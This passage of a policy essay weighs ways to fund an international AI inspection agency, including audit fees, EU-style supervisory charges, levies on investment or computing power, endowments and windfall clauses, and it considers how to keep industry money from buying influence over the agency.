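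An AI agency would have nothing as valuable to sell unless governments gave its certificates legal effect. Curl suggests charging for audits. He counts 45 companies with the resources to build their own foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products run on. If member states required each one to buy a yearly audit for about $200,000, the agency would receive about $9 million a year.

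That is 3 per cent of the agency's budget, or enough to pay about 46 people at ODET's rate. It would satisfy Curl's fifth principle, which requires only a contribution to running costs. To fund the whole agency, each company would have to pay $6.7 million. That is three times the $2.2 million that publicly traded American companies spend on average to comply with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a law on financial reporting. The expense would be negligible for Amazon but noticeable for some of the other companies.

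Audit fees also depend on a law that makes audits compulsory. If the United States didn't pass one, American companies could decline to be audited. The agency could still sell audits to companies that wanted a good report, but then it would have a reason to please them.

### Charges on the regulated industry

Governments can make an industry pay for its own supervision, as the EU does with the largest online platforms and search engines. Under Article 43 of the Digital Services Act, these services must pay fees to cover the European Commission's estimated costs of supervising them. The Commission divides the total among them in proportion to their monthly users in the EU, but no company pays more than 0.05 per cent of its worldwide net income from the previous year.

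Suppose supervision costs €70 million and three companies have 200 million, 100 million and 50 million users. Their shares are €40 million, €20 million and €10 million. But if the largest company made a profit of €20 billion, the cap limits its fee to €10 million. Either the other two have to pay more or the Commission is €30 million short.

The Commission charged €58.2 million in 2024 for its work in 2025, but the work cost €42.56 million, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026), partly because the Commission hired people later than planned. About half the money spent paid for the equivalent of about 138 full-time staff, and the rest paid for technical advice, software and other costs. The AI Office's two main enforcement units had about half as many people. The Commission can also underestimate its costs. Euronews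 (2025) reports that the fees collected in 2023 did not cover all the Commission's costs under the Act.

TikTok and Meta challenged their fees for 2023 in court. To compare services fairly, the Commission had estimated each service's users with a single method, using data from two outside firms, and attached the method to each company's bill. In *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025), the General Court accepted that the Commission could use a common method. But it held that the Commission should have adopted the method as a delegated act, a kind of EU rule that the European Parliament and member states can block.

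The court annulled the fee decisions but kept them in effect temporarily so that the Commission could correct the mistake. SCL's *General Court annuls European Commission's decisions setting supervisory fees* reports that the court found no error in the companies' duty to pay. The challenge therefore did little immediate harm to the Commission's income. But MLex's *Big tech's action to contest DSA supervisory fee* (2026) reports that Meta, Google, Amazon, TikTok and Stripchat, a pornography site, have brought new cases over how the Commission counts users and calculates profits across a corporate group. An international agency should expect similar cases, and would be safer if the treaty or the national laws behind it set out the whole fee formula.

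*Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) notes that the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine in August 2026, which makes OpenAI subject to the EU fee. But the money can pay only for supervision under the Digital Services Act, not for testing OpenAI's models under the AI Act. Because the cap depends on profit, a company that reports a loss owes nothing, however many users it has.

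Capping companies' contributions at a share of their profit would also limit what an international agency could raise. At 0.05 per cent, companies would need combined profits of $600 billion to provide $300 million. A cap based on revenue would suit AI better, since a developer can grow very large before it makes a profit.

The EU's direct power over companies is unusual, and two older arrangements are closer to what a worldwide agency might do. Under the WHO's Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, which states adopted in 2011, makers of flu vaccines, medicines and tests help fund the laboratory network that gives them virus samples and data. They were to pay half the network's running costs, or about $28 million a year at the start. The companies have a reason to pay because they want the samples. If AI companies paid half the agency's costs in return for something they wanted, such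 as early warnings about attacks on their models, they would contribute $150 million.

The International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds, which pay for damage from tanker spills, rely on compulsory contributions. Under the 1992 treaty, any company that receives more than 150,000 tonnes of oil by sea in a member state in a year has to contribute. Governments report how much oil each company received, and the companies pay the organisation directly. A treaty can therefore require companies to fund an intergovernmental body without the money passing through national budgets.

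The oil funds depend on governments to report honestly and enforce the duty to pay, and states can choose not to join. The United States never joined and has its own fund. This does little harm for oil spills because each system covers its own members' coasts, but a separate American fund for AI would not pay for inspections on behalf of other countries.

### A levy on investment, computing power or revenue

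Governments could instead charge a small percentage of what AI companies spend or earn. A levy of 0.041 per cent on about $725 billion of capital expenditure would cover the agency's whole cost. The four largest investors would pay $414 for every $1 million they invest. Amazon would owe about $91 million and Meta about $58 million.

Capital expenditure is easy to find in company accounts, but a developer that rents its computing power would pay very little under a levy on it. A levy on computing equipment would reach these developers too, because data centre owners would pass the cost on to their users. If about 65 per cent of the four companies' investment goes on servers and networking equipment, as at Alphabet, a rate of 0.064 per cent would raise the same $300 million. A few manufacturers could collect the levy when they sell the equipment. It would also apply to machines unrelated to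 frontier AI, but at that rate few buyers would be seriously worse off.

A levy on AI revenue would also reach companies that rent computing power. At a rate of 0.1 per cent, it would take $300 billion of AI revenue to raise $300 million. But Alphabet and Microsoft sell AI as part of other products, so they would have a lot of freedom to decide what counted as AI revenue. A developer testing a dangerous model before release might have no revenue from it.

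With a fixed rate, the agency's income would rise and fall with investment in the industry. If investment halved, the agency would get $150 million but might have just as many models to inspect. Governments could avoid this by agreeing on the budget first and recalculating the rate every year to cover it. The European Commission similarly starts from its estimated costs.

All four companies have their headquarters in the United States, so Congress would have to pass the levy on their worldwide investment. China would need a similar law for its developers to contribute. A levy on computing equipment would require legislation in the places that dominate the supply chain, namely the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Other governments could charge levies on data centres in their territory or on AI services sold there, but this would raise less.

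The United States has reasons to refuse the levy. American companies would pay the entire $300 million, whereas the US government would owe $66 million under the UN scale. Congress would be taxing its own companies to fund foreign inspections of them, and it might fear that other governments would later demand a higher rate. China might also object to reporting its companies' computing power to an agency that inspects them. The risk of companies building data centres elsewhere is a weaker objection, because a $10 billion data centre would owe only about $4 million.

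The IMO's proposed charge on emissions shows how strongly the United States can resist. In April 2025, 63 states supported a plan to charge ships that exceeded emission limits. The Maritime Executive's *Trump Takes Aim at IMO and the Net Zero Framework* puts the expected income at $10–15 billion a year, around 200 times the IMO's budget. Most of the money was meant for cleaner shipping, including help for developing countries.

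The American government threatened sanctions, tariffs, port fees and visa restrictions against countries that backed the Net-Zero Framework of the International Maritime Organization (IMO). In October 2025 the IMO's members voted 57 to 49 to postpone the plan for a year, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework* (2025). Supporters also had to worry about a rule that lets states with more than half of the world's registered tonnage overturn a decision afterwards. A similar rule based on computing power at an AI agency might let the United States veto decisions alone.

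In March 2026 the United States asked the IMO to abandon the plan, according to the National Law Review's *IMO Net-Zero Framework* (2026). President Trump later told the UN General Assembly that "there will be no global taxes" while he was president. In early December the IMO's members put off their decision again, until 2027, as ABC News' *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions* (2026) reports.

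Negotiators will now discuss a weaker text on shipping emissions. Carbon Brief's *UPDATED* (2026) describes an option that would let shipping companies invest in projects to cut emissions, and possibly profit from them, instead of paying into a common fund. An AI levy could be weakened in the same way if developers were allowed to count their own safety research as payment.

The charge failed despite support from the industry and, in 2025, from China. The Straits Times' *UN shipping agency talks end without carbon price deal* reports that the International Chamber of Shipping, a major trade body, said it was disappointed that governments had not reached a deal. The IMO's example is an imperfect guide to an AI levy, since the shipping charge was far larger than $300 million and would have raised fuel prices. But Trump objected to the principle of a global tax as well as to the cost. The United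 States could also block a levy on its own AI companies by doing nothing, whereas it had to pressure other countries to stop the shipping charge.

Willing countries could still go ahead on their own. The airline ticket charge for Unitaid, which the United Nations report on financing AI cites as an example, has brought in about $130 million a year. Participating countries collect it under their own laws, without needing every other country to join. A group of large markets could similarly put a charge on AI services sold to their residents. They would need to raise more than twice as much as Unitaid's charge, and the United States might threaten them as it threatened the IMO's members.

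### Endowments and windfall profits

An endowment is money that an organisation invests so that it can spend the returns. If the agency could safely spend 4 per cent of its endowment each year, it would need $7.5 billion to cover its budget. A gift the size of Turner's would provide only $40 million a year. The four companies could fund the whole endowment with less than four days of their capital expenditure.

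An endowment is the only kind of voluntary money that clearly passes Curl's test, because donors can't take it back once they have paid. It would also protect the agency if the United States refused to pay its dues. But it would be hard to persuade anyone to give so much at once to a body they won't control. Member governments may also be reluctant, since they often use the yearly budget to correct an organisation that is performing badly. The agency would have to avoid investing the endowment in AI companies, or its income could fall when it restricted one of them.

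Another idea is to take a share of future profits. In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a "windfall clause", in which AI companies would promise to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. For example, a company that promised 1 per cent of its profits above $100 billion would pay $300 million if it made $130 billion. The promise costs a company little while such profits seem unlikely, so it may be easier to obtain than a levy.

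Under a windfall clause, a company could pay nothing in a year when it made $99 billion in profit, but the agency would need money for inspections before AI becomes that profitable. The agency would also have a financial interest in the companies it inspects becoming extremely rich. A windfall clause seems better suited to sharing AI's benefits with poorer countries, because that can wait until companies make such large profits.

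The sources differ greatly in what they would leave the agency if the United States refused to cooperate:

| Source | What would raise $300 million a year | Who has to agree | If the United States refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessed contributions | Dues on the UN scale | Member states | $234 million remains |
| Voluntary contributions | Ten donors giving $30 million each | The donors | Other donors can still give |
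| Audit fees | $6.7 million from each of 45 companies | Mainly the companies' host states | American companies need not pay |
| Levy on the four companies' investment | 0.041 per cent of $725 billion | The United States | Nothing remains |
| Endowment | $7.5 billion, spending 4 per cent a year | The donors, once | The income continues |

### Keeping industry money from buying influence

A regulator funded by industry may hesitate to act against the companies that pay for it. The EU's supervisory fee on online platforms gives some reason to think this can be avoided. In 2025, the European Commission sent the platforms funding its work more than 80 requests for information, opened four formal proceedings and imposed its first fine under the Digital Services Act. The fine, against X, was €120 million, about twice that year's total fees. This is only moderate evidence, because outsiders can't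 see which cases the Commission decided not to bring.

The companies must pay the fee and can't choose their regulator or decide how it spends the money. Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture lacks these protections, since Anthropic selected the evaluator and pays it directly. If the AI agency charged for audits, governments should set the price and the agency should choose the auditors.

A compulsory fee can still give companies leverage if they regularly renegotiate it. American drug companies must pay fees that fund much of the Food and Drug Administration's work on new medicines. Before Congress renews the programme, which it must do every five years, the agency negotiates with the industry over goals such as how quickly it will review applications. A permanent formula would give AI companies fewer chances to bargain.

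Pooling the companies' payments in one account would also help, because no company could then say that it had funded a particular inspection. The agency could apply Daugirdas's cap to gifts, but a cap would conflict with a levy based on investment, since Amazon alone would provide about 30 per cent of the budget. With a cap of 10 per cent per company, the four together could pay only $120 million. A cap matters less for a levy, because Amazon could not legally withhold its share, though it could still lobby Congress to repeal the law.

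Governments also have to decide who collects the levy. If national treasuries collect it and pass it on, the agency has little financial contact with the companies, but a government can withhold the money during a dispute. Having companies pay the agency directly, as in the oil funds, avoids that risk, but the agency then has to pursue companies that don't pay. Direct payment seems better for an agency that expects to disagree with its largest member.

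None of these safeguards removes the agency's financial interest in the industry's growth. If a fixed-rate levy on investment were the agency's only income, an agency order that halved investment would halve that income. Member states could reduce this conflict of interest by setting the budget separately from the levy, or by paying half the budget themselves. With $150 million from dues and $150 million from companies, the agency would keep operating if it lost either source, though at half its size.

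### Startups and thresholds

A percentage levy would spare startups a flat fee. A company that spent $500,000 a year on computing would owe $205 at the rate of 0.041 per cent. Collecting such small sums from thousands of companies might cost more than the levy brought in, so the agency would lose almost nothing by exempting these companies.

The existing charges use thresholds that fit their industries. The oil funds exempt companies that receive 150,000 tonnes or less. The EU's supervisory fee applies only to services that about 10 per cent or more of the EU's population use every month, and 24 services met that threshold at the end of 2025. User numbers would be a poor threshold for frontier AI because a model can do serious harm before its release, as in the attack on Hugging Face.

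Spending on computing power is a better guide, provided it includes rented computers. If the levy started once a company spent $1 billion a year, a developer whose spending grew from $1 billion to $1.1 billion would owe about $455,000 if the levy applied to all of its spending, but $41,000 if it applied only to the amount above $1 billion. Charging only the excess removes the incentive to stay just below the threshold, and would reduce the agency's income from the four largest investors by less than $2 million a year.

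A company might also split its spending among subsidiaries to stay below the threshold. The law would therefore have to count a corporate group as one payer, and the cases over the EU fee suggest that companies would challenge how it did so. Fast growth is easier to deal with, because the agency could charge a developer based on its expected spending for the current year and correct the bill once the accounts were ready.
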